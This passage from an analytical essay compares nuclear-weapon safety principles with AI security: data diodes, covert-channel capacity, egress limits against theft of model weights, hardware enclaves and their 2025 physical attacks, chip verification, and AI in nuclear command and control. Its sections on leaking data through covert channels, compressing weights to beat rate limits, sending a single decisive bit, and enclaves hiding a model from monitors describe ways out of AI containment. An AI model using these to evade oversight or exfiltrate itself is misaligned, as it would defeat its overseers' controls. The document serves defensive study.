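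The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US nuclear plants, issued a cybersecurity rule in March 2009 and compliance guidance in January 2010, according to a timeline from Sandia National Laboratories. The rule covers computers and networks used for safety, security and emergency functions, and support systems that could affect them. According to the NRC's summary, plants must guard against attacks that tamper with data or software, block access to systems, or affect how equipment operates. In a 2022 draft, the NRC describes the standard as "high assurance" of protection, which has no numerical threshold, unlike Walske's limits for weapons.

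One-way links appear in the guidance, Regulatory Guide 5.71, which sorts a plant's digital equipment into levels, with safety equipment at the most protected one. In its model design, data may flow only outward from the two most protected levels. Waterfall Security, which sells one-way gateways, states that the guide recommends them as stronger than firewalls. That is a fair reading, but the guide describes only one approach that NRC staff will accept, and a plant may propose another.

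EPRI, the electric power industry's research institute, describes a similar separation between the systems that operate a plant and those that monitor and diagnose it. Readings pass from the first group to the second through one-way devices or simple analog signals, such as a voltage that rises with temperature. Both groups can then use the same sensors, but the monitoring computers have no path to send commands back.

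A one-way link pointing outward can't bring in software updates, so technicians carry them in on portable drives or laptops. The link and the technicians together form a slow two-way connection, which is why the NRC's guidance also covers portable devices and maintenance. A technician can inspect each item, which is an advantage over a cable, but the protection then depends on the technician doing so every time.

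The guidance is still changing. Gavrilas's *Response to SRM-CTH210414-NSIR, Issuance of Regulatory Guide 5.71, Revision 1* records that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a revised version on February 3, 2023. In June 2026, the NRC (2026) proposed moving its physical security rules, including those on cybersecurity, from prescribed measures toward performance criteria. This would give plants more freedom to choose their defenses. It could also make inspections harder, since an inspector can see whether a link has a receiver but would have to judge whether software controls work as well as a one-way link.

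### AI models on classified networks

A finished AI model suits an air gap because it can run without contacting its developer. In 2024 Microsoft announced a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies, on a cloud with no internet connection. By September 2026 the practice was routine. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon runs leading commercial models on its classified systems, which the government keeps separate from the public internet.

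The Pentagon was then replacing Anthropic's models after a dispute over contract terms. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said about 90 percent of the classified work had already moved to other companies' models. He also wanted several suppliers, because the leading model can change every month.

Each time staff replace a model, they bring a very large set of weights across the air gap. They can check a digital signature to confirm that the files are the ones the supplier released, but they can't confirm how the model will behave by reading its weights, as they might with a short program. The more often they replace models to keep up with the market, the more often they have to accept one they can't fully inspect.

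Answers cross the gap in the other direction. The military's Maven system, which helps staff analyze intelligence and choose targets, was among the first to change models, and people act on its answers. Vincent also quotes an official who uses the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform and refuses to look at staff work that hasn't been through AI at least once. An air gap can stop a model from sending an email, but it can't stop an officer from reading a bad recommendation on a screen and carrying it out.

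Isolation also makes AI less useful. A second official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a commercial model at home could accomplish as much as four hours on government systems. The unclassified platform did not let the official build agents or connect the model to an inbox. This is one person's estimate, but a difference that large would create strong pressure to add connections.

### Covert channels and the Orange Book

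Where some connection has to remain, engineers can ask how fast data could leak through it. Besides the known links, data can leave through covert channels like the ones Lampson described. According to *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, using one may require a lot of processing per bit, as well as error-correcting codes, because other activity on the machine garbles the signal.

A channel's capacity is the number of bits per second that someone could send through it reliably. Suppose a program can make a shared machine run fast or slow $r$ times a second, and an observer misreads each signal with probability $p$. The capacity is

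$$C = r\,[1 - H(p)], \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

With ten signals a second and 10 percent misread, the channel's capacity is 5.3 bits per second. If the machine's owner adds random delays until the observer misreads 40 percent, capacity falls to about 0.3 bits per second. It reaches zero only when the observer does no better than guessing. Short of that point, noise reduces the leak without ending it, somewhat as a thicker metal wall does.

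The US Defense Department turned this into limits in its 1985 criteria for secure computers, known as the Orange Book. Its section *A Guideline on Covert Channels* treats anything above 100 bits per second as high and channels below one bit per second as acceptable for most purposes. A secure system should also be able to record the use of any channel that might exceed one bit every ten seconds. For the higher security classes, developers had to search for covert channels and measure or estimate the capacity of each.

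These limits quantify Lampson's version of permitted leakage. Sandia derived its limit on leaked energy from what a detonator needs to fire, but the figure of 100 bits per second came from the speed of computer terminals at the time, on the reasoning that nobody should call a system secure if it leaks data as fast as an ordinary terminal prints it. The lower limit was a compromise, because closing slow channels often slowed the whole machine for its legitimate users.

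Neither figure depends on how much damage the leaked data could do. At one bit per second, a program could leak a 256-bit encryption key in just over four minutes, and the key might unlock everything else.

### Centuries for the weights, seconds for a message

Leaked information also adds up over time. If $C$ is the total rate at which data can leave, $t$ the time available and $B_c$ the smallest harmful amount, a limit works as long as

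$$C\,t < B_c.$$

The weights of a large AI model make $B_c$ very large. One terabyte of weights is 8 trillion bits, which takes about 93 days to send at a million bits per second and about 250 years at a thousand bits per second. A message of 1,000 characters is only 8,000 bits and takes eight seconds at the slower rate.

| Outgoing limit, bits per second | 256-bit key | Message of 1,000 characters | 1 terabyte of weights |
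|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 minutes | 2.2 hours | 250,000 years |
| 100 | 2.6 seconds | 80 seconds | 2,500 years |
| 1,000 | 0.3 seconds | 8 seconds | 250 years |
| 1,000,000 | Almost instant | Almost instant | 93 days |

A limit can therefore stop the theft of a whole model but still let a harmful instruction through. Lowering the limit further doesn't help much, because even at one bit per second the instruction gets out within hours.

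Compression weakens the protection that a limit on outgoing data gives the weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a thief might shrink the weights by a factor of 16 to 100, cutting the time for a theft from months to days. At a million bits per second, a theft that takes 93 days without compression would take about six days with 16-fold compression and about 22 hours with 100-fold. At a thousand bits per second, the time would fall from 250 years to about 16 years or two and a half years.

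Defenders can use compression too, because most of what a language model sends its users is text. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, shrank samples of chatbot conversations to about a tenth of their size without losing anything. They did this by using a language model to predict the text, with small additions trained on particular topics. If a service compresses its outgoing text by a factor of $m$, it can lower its limit by the same factor without sending its users less. If a thief compresses $M$ bits of weights by a factor of $k$, and the original limit was $R$, the theft takes

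$$t = \frac{m}{k}\cdot\frac{M}{R}.$$

With $m=10$, the original 93 days become 58 if the thief manages 16-fold compression and 9 at 100-fold. The defender's compression only partly offsets the thief's in both cases, but it gives the defender ten times as long to notice as it would have without it.

### Limits at AI companies

Anthropic announced such limits in May 2025, when it introduced stronger safeguards with its model Claude Opus 4. Its more than 100 security controls included "preliminary egress bandwidth controls," which restrict how fast data can leave the systems that hold its models' weights. Unusually heavy outgoing traffic could be a sign of theft, and the company's security systems can block it. Anthropic hoped eventually to set the limits low enough that even a thief who had broken into much of its network would find it very hard to get the weights out before anyone noticed.

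This plan combines a slow leak with an alarm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company has a 5 percent chance each day of noticing a theft in progress. The chance that the thief finishes first is

$$(1-0.05)^t,$$

where $t$ is in days. It is under 1 percent for a theft that takes 93 days, but about 74 percent for one that takes six. Compression therefore matters more than it may seem to, since a 16-fold reduction in time turns a nearly hopeless theft into a likely success. Better detection would help as much as a lower limit.

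Anthropic was fairly open about the weaknesses. Its detailed report says the safeguards target attackers other than governments, and Anthropic said the first version would "almost certainly not be perfect." It also planned better protection against sophisticated insiders. An employee could bypass the network limit by carrying out a terabyte of data on a memory card smaller than a postage stamp.

The company reported that setting the limits also improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks, because its staff had to find out how data was leaving their systems. Pantex did similar work when it searched for every pipe and cable that entered an assembly room.

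The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI blocked internet connections unless staff had approved them, and kept some of its technology on offline computers. These measures control which connections exist, and a company can combine them with a rate limit, which controls how much data can pass through those connections.

Outside researchers have generally supported limits on outgoing data. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research proposed that AI servers be able to upload only about as much as their customers need. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends upload limits alongside other defenses and cites Anthropic's use of such limits. It also suggests that servers send messages only in reply to incoming ones, so that nobody could start a transfer from inside.

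According to Rinberg and colleagues, whose team included two Anthropic employees, limits on outgoing data are attractive mainly because they cap theft over the network whatever method an attacker uses. If only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes that way. The argument doesn't depend on a list of possible attacks, and in that respect it is close to Sandia's idea of assured safety. But it holds only if the company accounts for every route out and an attacker can't alter the device that enforces the limit.

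The guarantee covers only the amount of data, though, not its value. A terabyte of weights compressed by a factor of 100 is 10 gigabytes, so a usable copy of the model could leave the building without exceeding the limit. A description of a valuable training method might fill only a few pages, which no practical limit would stop.

### What ten bits can do

Rinberg and colleagues also tested how useful a very small amount of information can be. Claude Haiku, a small model, attempted problems in mathematics, science and programming, then wrote ten yes/no questions about each solution. Claude Opus, a stronger model, answered the questions, and Haiku revised its work. The computer running Opus could reproduce the questions by running its own copy of Haiku, so only the ten answers, or ten bits, needed to leave it for each problem. A full answer from Opus would have taken thousands of bits.

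Haiku then solved between 7 and 72 percent of the problems it had failed and a stronger model had solved, depending on the test. The team therefore suggests letting the most capable models send out only yes/no answers and having a weaker model outside write the full text.

Most of the improvement did not come from the ten bits. When Haiku answered its own questions, with no help from Opus, it usually did almost as well:

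| Test | Haiku's own answers | Opus's answers |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 19% | 23% |
| Geometry | 28% | 37% |
| Competition mathematics | 11% | 7% |
| Programming | 36% | 38% |
| Very difficult expert questions | 6.5% | 7.9% |

The percentages are the share of those failed problems that Haiku then solved. Opus had the correct solutions when it answered, which it would not have on a new problem. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a company could run a useful service on ten bits per question.

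It is more useful for judging the danger of small leaks. In some of the successful cases, Opus confirmed nearly everything and a single "no" exposed the one mistake that mattered. That bit was valuable because Haiku had already solved the rest of the problem. The average benefit of ten bits across an exam is therefore a poor guide to the most harm that one well-placed bit could do.

Limits on energy differ from limits on information mainly in having a stable threshold. A detonator needs a certain amount of energy to fire, and engineers can measure that amount, which changes little from year to year. Model weights have a rough threshold, because a small fragment is worth much less than the whole, but it falls as compression improves. For a message there may be no threshold at all. In 1775 Boston's colonists arranged to hang one lantern in a church tower if British troops were leaving by land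 and two if by water. The choice carried one bit, and it mattered because the people watching had agreed on its meaning and were ready to act.

A stronglink also responds to a pattern rather than an amount of energy, but accidents are extremely unlikely to produce the right pattern. An AI system that can work out which message will have an effect and deliberately send it removes that protection.

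A limit on how much data an AI can send out can still contain it if the people outside also restrict how they use its answers. When the isolated theorem prover answers "yes", the only result is one more theorem on a list. The same one-bit answer to whether a new drug is safe to sell could kill people if it is wrong.

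## Hardware enclaves for AI chips

AI companies often run their models on computers that belong to someone else, and the owner of such a computer could read a model's weights from its memory. A limit on outgoing data slows theft over the network but does not stop the owner from doing this. A hardware enclave is meant to prevent it by keeping code and data encrypted in a part of the processor, hidden from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from the staff who run it.

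### How an enclave works

Encryption has protected stored data and network traffic for decades, but a processor normally has to decrypt data before it can compute with it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide from a security company and an AI developer, explains that methods for computing directly on encrypted data are not yet practical for large models. An enclave instead restricts where the decrypted data can exist:

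1. The processor generates an encryption key and keeps it inside the chip. It encrypts whatever the enclave writes to memory, so the operating system sees only scrambled data. It also disables the debugging features that would let an administrator watch the program run.
2. As the enclave starts, the hardware computes a measurement, which is a short fingerprint of the code it has loaded. Any change to the code changes the fingerprint.
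3. The hardware signs a statement that contains the measurement. This step is attestation. The signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer, which vouches that the chip is genuine.
4. The owner of a secret, such as the developer of a model, checks the signature and compares the measurement with the expected one. If they match, the owner sends the key that decrypts the weights.
5. The code inside decrypts the weights, runs the model and encrypts the answer before sending it out.

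Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* adds that attestation has to satisfy both the developer, who wants proof before releasing the weights, and the user, who wants it before sending a private question.

The fourth step resembles a stronglink, because a path opens only for one distinctive pattern. Current processors use 384-bit measurements, so the wrong program would match by accident about once in $2^{384} \approx 4 \times 10^{115}$ tries. That is far stricter than anything Carl Walske required of a weapon, but these odds are a poor measure of security, because an attacker who obtained a chip's signing key could sign a false statement instead of guessing.

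A correct measurement shows only that the right program started. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the check typically happens once, at startup. If an intruder exploits a flaw in that program an hour later, the measurement will still be correct. Attestations are also hard to validate in practice. VentureBeat cites a survey in which 84 percent of respondents had difficulty doing so.

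### Enclaves on AI hardware in 2026

Large models run on graphics chips, or GPUs. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, identifies NVIDIA's H100 as the first GPU with an enclave mode. The ordinary processor beside the GPU handles the user's text and the model's weights before passing them on, so both chips need an enclave, with an encrypted connection between them.

| Hardware | Enclave support in 2026 |
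|---|---|
| Intel server processors | TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine |
| AMD server processors | SEV-SNP, which does the same |
| Arm processors | A design called CCA, with no production hardware as of September |
| NVIDIA H100 | First GPU with an enclave mode |
| NVIDIA HGX B200 and B300 | Up to eight GPUs together, with encrypted links between them |
| NVIDIA Grace Blackwell NVL72 and Rubin NVL8 | Support announced in October |

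Enclaves used to have a reputation for being slow, but NVIDIA now advertises that they run at up to 98 percent of normal performance. In its own tests on a large open model, performance fell by between 1 and 7.5 percent, depending on how many requests the machine handled at once and how long they were. Even a 7.5 percent loss is a modest sacrifice for a company that considers its weights its most valuable property.

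Enclaves appeal both to businesses that want to keep AI companies from reading their data and to AI companies that want to keep cloud providers from reading their weights. For the first group, the Canadian developer Cohere began offering its models inside enclaves on September 16, 2026. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports the company's claim that neither Cohere nor the cloud provider can see a customer's data. For the second group, NVIDIA introduced a version of its enclaves on October 21 that lets developers of frontier models manage their own software on rented machines. *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (Sina, 2026), a Chinese news report, lists Google, Microsoft and CoreWeave among the cloud companies that support NVIDIA's enclaves.

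*Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a LessWrong post, gives about a 70 percent chance that OpenAI and Anthropic will both launch services of this kind by mid-2027. For models with dangerous capabilities, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that a developer might keep the weights in enclaves from the start of training, so that even its own staff never have direct access to them. This would guard against an insider stealing the weights on a memory card, which a network limit cannot prevent.

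### What the enclave keeps from whom

A nuclear weapon's energy barrier protects the world by keeping energy out. An enclave also keeps out interference, since the operating system cannot alter the code inside, but its main purpose is to keep secrets in for their owner. It is not designed to protect anyone from what the contents might do.

Cohere's *Security Model* is unusually clear about who can still do what:

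| Party | What the enclave hides from it | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Questions and answers | Stop or restart the machine |
| Someone watching the network | The contents of messages | See their timing and size |
| Author of the code inside | Nothing that the code handles | Write code that records or sends out data |

The last row explains why Cohere plans to publish the software that runs in its enclaves. Attestation can prove that a particular program is running, but an auditor still has to read that program to find out whether it logs or exports the data it processes.

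A language model inside an enclave is in a similar position to that code. It works on the decrypted data, and its answers leave through a channel built for them. If the model also has a browser, the enclave will encrypt its web traffic like any other traffic. Restricting what the model can send also requires a sandbox or a limit on outgoing data. *NVIDIA Local AI Systems Give America Private, Secure Access* (Delgado, 2026) describes OpenShell, a separate NVIDIA tool that provides sandboxing for agents.

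An enclave can make a misbehaving model harder to catch. OpenAI uses monitors that read what its agents write, and a company cannot do this if an enclave hides its customers' traffic from it. A developer could put an automated monitor inside the enclave that sends out only an alarm, but the monitor would need its own audit, and staff investigating an alarm might not be able to see what caused it.

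Cohere lists the operator's power to stop the machine as a remaining risk, because a customer may lose the service. The same power is reassuring to anyone worried about the model, because people outside an enclave can still turn the model off even if they can't see what it is doing.

### The physical attacks of 2025

In autumn 2025, university researchers published three attacks on Intel and AMD enclaves. According to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025), WireTap came from Georgia Tech and Purdue, Battering RAM came from KU Leuven and Birmingham, and the equipment for these two attacks cost between $50 and $1,000. Both worked only on machines with an older type of memory. TEE.fail, published in late October, worked on the newer type, so it could be used against the enclaves that AI companies were adopting.

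All three attacks required physical access to the server, and TEE.fail also required control of its operating system. The researchers could recover secrets from encrypted memory, including signing keys, which undermined attestation as well. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, reports that the TEE.fail team produced an attestation with nonsensical measurements that still passed at Intel's highest level of trust. NVIDIA's GPUs depend on the processor's enclave, and SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying that their attack broke GPU attestation too.

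Losing attestation is worse than losing one machine's data. If someone steals a signing key from one server, users elsewhere may trust a fake enclave and send it their secrets. Warheads do not have this problem, because the failure of one warhead's energy barrier does not weaken the barriers in others.

Neither Intel nor AMD considered the attacks a breach of its security guarantees. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and adds that AMD plans no mitigations. Both companies had excluded physical attacks before these ones appeared, so a careful customer could have known that they were not covered.

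In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the security writer Bruce Schneier objects that secure enclaves are supposed to withstand physical access. His objection is strong where a seller has promised that the building's owner cannot read the data. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), a copy of a news article, counts more than a dozen organizations whose assurances about enclaves were confusing, misleading or false. The objection is weaker against the narrower claim that an enclave stops other customers, remote intruders and administrators who never touch the hardware. The 2025 attacks leave that claim mostly intact, and the threats it covers are probably more common than physical attacks. The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research.

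The narrower claim is not enough for the weights of dangerous models. The research organization RAND has defined five levels of security for model weights, and the top two are meant to withstand attacks by capable states. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that RAND requires enclaves at those levels to protect against physical attacks. Intel and AMD expressly decline to promise that protection. Weapon designers could not narrow their claims in this way, because Walske's limits covered aircraft crashes.

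### Fixes since 2025

The weakness is in the processors' memory encryption, which is built into the chip's circuitry. Sakurai (2026) judges in *TEE Anchor* that waiting for a robust hardware fix is not realistic as of 2026. An earlier Intel enclave for personal computers resisted this class of attack, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow. Software countermeasures exist but are likely to be expensive.

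Engineers have begun to verify who looks after a server. Intel has a scheme in which the owner signs a certificate for each processor, and AMD has a scheme for cloud providers. Sakurai's design works with chips from several makers and adds about five milliseconds to the check. These checks let a user refuse a server kept by an unknown person, even if its attestation looks genuine.

This is a sensible improvement, but it requires the user to trust the cloud provider again, which an enclave was supposed to make unnecessary. Sakurai's design does not protect against an attacker who can physically reach the provider's machines, and relies on the provider's guards to keep such attackers out.

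Some services have added their own protections. Meta says its design for WhatsApp would prevent attackers from impersonating its servers, although it did not dispute that TEE.fail could extract secrets from the AMD enclave the design relies on.

Old flaws also remain where nobody has installed the fixes. In April 2026, Intel (2026) responded to a researcher who claimed to have extracted an important key from one of its older chips. According to Intel's analysis, the machines lacked current updates and a recommended factory setting. As with the bonds at Pantex, the protection existed but had to be present on each unit.

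### Modules that erase their keys

Some hardware does include physical attack in its promise. Banks and certificate authorities keep their most important keys in hardware security modules, which are small computers in hardened cases. The US standard for such devices is FIPS 140-3, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2019. It has four levels:

- Level 1 asks for little physical protection beyond ordinary production-quality parts.
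- Level 2 requires evidence of tampering, such as a broken seal.
- Level 3 requires a module with a removable cover to erase its unprotected keys when somebody opens it.
- Level 4 requires an envelope that detects intrusion from any direction and erases the keys at once. The module must also shut down or erase them if temperature or voltage leaves the normal range.

A Level 4 module comes close to Sandia's order of failure, in which the weaklink dies before the barrier gives way. If $t_E$ is the time at which the module finishes erasing its key and $t_A$ is the time at which an intruder could read it, the design works as long as

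$$t_E < t_A.$$

After that, the intruder may open the case completely and find only encrypted data.

The resemblance is weaker in how the part fails. A fire disables a weaklink capacitor directly, whereas a module has to detect an intrusion and then respond to it. The sensing circuit has to stay active as long as the module holds unprotected keys, so many modules contain a battery. Designers can make the module more like a weaklink by storing the key in memory that goes blank without power, so that a dead battery also destroys the key. But an intruder, unlike a fire, may look for a way in that the sensors do not detect.

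A bigger difference is that an erased key often has copies, while a destroyed weaklink disables its weapon because no spare elsewhere can take its place during the accident. Owners keep backup keys because a module that erases its key after a false alarm could otherwise lock, for example, a bank out of its own records. The more readily a module erases its key, the more its owner needs backups.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company keeps ten copies of a model's key in excellent modules, each with a one-in-a-million chance of giving it up in a year. An eleventh copy sits in a forgotten backup, with a chance of one in a hundred. The chance that a thief gets the key from at least one of them is

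$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{10}(1-10^{-2}) \approx 1\%.$$

Almost all of that risk comes from the backup. Better modules would barely reduce it, but deleting the backup would reduce it about a thousandfold. Backups of the weights create a similar problem. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that insecure ones may defeat the confidentiality that an enclave provides, and a thief with an unencrypted copy doesn't need a key.

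Most AI servers have no envelope that erases keys when someone opens the machine. Building one for an AI server would be much harder than building one for a hardware security module, which may be no bigger than a circuit board. An AI server produces a lot of heat and needs thick power cables, cooling and very fast network links, all of which have to pass through the envelope. Technicians also have to replace failed parts, and each repair would look like an attack.

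### Enclaves in chip governance

Attestation seems well suited to a problem facing governments that want to limit or verify AI development. An inspector needs to know what a company has been running on its chips, but the company will not reveal its weights or training methods. A signed statement from the chip could give the inspector that information without disclosing anything else.

Several proposals use this idea. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit suggested that AI chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights they are training, so that inspectors could later check a developer's account of a training run. A 2025 proposal for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees," by James Petrie, Onni Aarne and colleagues, adds a separate processor that monitors how the chip is used. It places the hardware in a tamper-responding enclosure in case the owner attacks it.

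Location is a simpler thing to verify. In 2024 Asher Brass and Aarne proposed that a trusted server send a chip a random number, which the chip signs and returns. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply takes a time $t$, the chip's distance $d$ from the server satisfies

$$d \le \frac{c\,t}{2},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometers. A bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025 would require some form of location verification for exported AI chips.

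The best practical argument for these schemes is that much of the hardware already exists. AI companies and their customers pay for signing keys and attestation for commercial reasons, so governments would not have to persuade chipmakers to develop the hardware from scratch.

The 2025 attacks are a serious objection here because the government under inspection owns the chips. A cloud customer can choose a provider with good physical security, but an inspector cannot rely on a government to guard its chips against itself. The government can keep the chips for years and employ skilled people to extract their keys. With a chip's key, it could use a machine in one country to respond to an inspector's checks in place of a chip in another.

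Yet physical attacks may matter less for governance than for secrecy. Suppose that extracting the key from one chip takes a day of skilled work. One compromised chip might be enough to expose a customer's secrets, but falsifying the statements of 10,000 chips would take 40 people a year. A government could afford that, but would find it hard to hide from inspectors who may visit without warning and open a few machines. A large training run needs thousands of chips, so a verification scheme can tolerate a few compromised ones, much as a detonator tolerates energy below its threshold.

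Even if chips were tamper-proof, knowing which program they run would not reveal its purpose. The same training code can produce a model that designs medicines or one that designs poisons, depending on the data. An inspector could ask for attestations about the data too, but someone would have to decide which data are dangerous and write a program that recognizes them.

The scheme also requires trust in the company that makes the chips. Whoever controls the manufacturer's root keys could vouch for false statements, and a government that buys foreign chips has reason to worry about hidden controls. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over suspected back doors in its H20 chip. NVIDIA denied there were any, and argued the following month that building kill switches into chips would give hackers and hostile states a way to attack them. Publishing the designs would help. But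 even Cohere, which plans to open its own software to auditors, says some of the firmware beneath it is closed and customers have to trust the vendors who supply it.

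## AI in nuclear command and control

An AI system can affect whether somebody uses a warhead without having any contact with the warhead itself. Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the network of sensors, people and equipment through which a president learns of an attack, decides how to respond and sends orders to the forces. The United States is modernizing its NC3, and officials must decide how much AI to use in it. The warhead's exclusion region is at the end of this network, so it can stop only errors that reach it as a wrong signal.

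### From sensor to warhead

In simplified form, the US path has five stages:

| Stage | What happens | Where AI could come in |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Satellites detect the heat of a launch, and radars track the missiles | Telling missiles from other objects |
| Warning officers and advisers | They judge whether the attack is real and brief the president | Combining intelligence, drafting assessments, suggesting responses |
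| President | The president decides and sends an order with codes that show it is genuine | Indirectly, through the briefing |
| Crew | They check the codes and carry out the launch procedure | Routing or checking messages |
| Weapon | The stronglinks receive their patterns and open | None needed |

The exclusion region lies entirely in the last row. The work in the first row is already partly automated. Agahi (2026) notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that existing warning systems use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, while people interpret the results.

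If a software fault in a bomber's equipment puts stray power on a cable leading to the weapon, the stronglink blocks it because the power does not carry the right pattern. This is true whether a person or an AI model wrote the faulty code. But the protection depends on the software not having the pattern, which expresses human intent. If designers let a computer store the pattern and send it without human action, a fault could unlock the stronglink.

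Now suppose the warning system is faulty and reports an attack that is not happening. The president believes the report and orders a launch. The crew check the codes, which are genuine, and supply the correct pattern. The missile follows its expected path, so the second stronglink opens too. Every part of the weapon has worked as its designers intended.

This disaster would not count as a failure under the safety rules. Walske's limits apply only until the weapon receives its prearm signal. The House panel's category of control covers unauthorized use, but the president authorized this launch. The codes would not have stopped the launch either, because they verify who sent the order but not whether the reason for it was true.

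### False alarms with people in charge

Computers produced false warnings of nuclear attack before modern AI. In June 1980 a failed computer chip at the US warning center produced reports of incoming Soviet missiles, and bomber crews started their engines before officers established that there was no attack. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a computer's warning of US missiles was false. He knew the system was new and doubted that the United States would start a war with only a handful of missiles.

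Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, suggests that people who want a "human in the loop" presumably have someone like Petrov in mind. In a more recent case, people trusted a false report. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, describe how US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East during the war with Iran that spring, after an intelligence report circulating in the US military identified its cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons program. According to Keating's summary, an analyst using AI had misidentified the cargo, and military planes were in the air before anyone found the mistake.

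The account comes from four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Nobody has explained publicly how the analyst used AI, so it is unclear how much of the error came from the software. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs wargames at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers existed long before AI. Schneider worries that AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to see where its data came from.

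Still, the incident is a good small-scale example of a valid order with a false premise. People made every decision, so a rule requiring human approval would have changed nothing. People also caught the error, but they had time to do so, whereas a president who believes missiles are on their way may have only minutes.

### What governments have promised

The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of US nuclear policy, promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise to warning and advice. Most later commitments are narrower.

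In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first such statement by the two countries' leaders. The commitment is political, has no means of verification, and does not cover the information the decision depends on.

Congress followed in December with a clause in its annual defense law. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) describes the clause as adopting the policy from Lima. The text, in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, has two parts. Congress first endorses careful use of AI to strengthen warning networks and make planning more efficient. It then declares that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards" in three respects:

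- how the weapons function
- how the forces confirm that an order really comes from the command authorities
- the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human action

Encode, an advocacy group, helped develop the clause. Its *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* presents the clause as ensuring that final authorization stays under human control. This overstates the clause's effect, since it is a statement of policy with no penalty or inspection attached. The third safeguard also covers only the execution of a decision, so AI could shape nearly everything the president hears beforehand without violating it.

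A draft of the next defense law would go further by prohibiting AI in any decision to start the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon, though not in choosing nuclear targets. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished the draft on June 10, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would also create a record of AI failures and near misses, which would be valuable because near misses such as the one involving the Chinese ship otherwise tend to reach the public through leaks. On October 22, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to put strong protections in the bill.

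The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which U.S. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on June 2, would ban AI from selecting nuclear targets as well as from carrying out a launch or detonation.

Meanwhile, the military is bringing AI into the warning stage. According to Agahi, Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force in 2024 that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to reduce false missile tracks. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that would combine data from satellites, radar and other sources and find connections analysts might miss. None of the launch bans would stop either program.

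### Rules for nuclear software

Nuclear surety is the US government's term for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control, and its rules cover ordinary software. Air Force manual AFMAN 91-119 sets safety criteria for the software in nuclear weapon systems. For the most critical programs, the Air Force also uses a nuclear safety cross-check analysis, in which people independent of the developer look for mistakes or malicious changes that could contribute to an unauthorized launch.

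That method works best when a reviewer can trace what each part of a program does. In a machine-learning system, reviewers can trace the code that runs the model, but not the weights on which its conclusions depend. Machine learning has no equally well-established public surety standard. Section 1638 states a goal for AI but does not specify a test, and weapon-system criteria may not apply to software as far removed from the weapon as a program that helps an analyst write a briefing.

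Gillibrand's bill comes closer to setting a standard, though it doesn't specify a permitted failure rate. The Pentagon would have to test a high-consequence AI application in realistic conditions, document its failure modes and assumptions, prepare fallback procedures, keep logs and monitor the application after deployment. An official no lower than an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to approve the application in writing. The bill's definition of such applications includes uses relating to NC3, so these checks could apply to warning software as well as weapons.

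### The case for AI in warning

AI could improve missile warning, which could prevent a war. It could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or notice when a sensor appears to be malfunctioning. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) write in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that automation has improved safety in airliners and nuclear power plants. They argue that, used properly, it could reduce accidents in nuclear operations and give leaders more time in a crisis.

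In 2019, Horowitz and colleagues distinguished older automation, which follows human-written rules, from modern machine learning. Rule-based systems had worked in nuclear operations for decades, though they often did badly in situations their designers had not foreseen. An enemy could fool machine learning systems with false data, and Horowitz and colleagues judged the technology too immature to operate independently in nuclear operations. They also thought cautious government bureaucracies were unlikely to be among the first to adopt it for such work.

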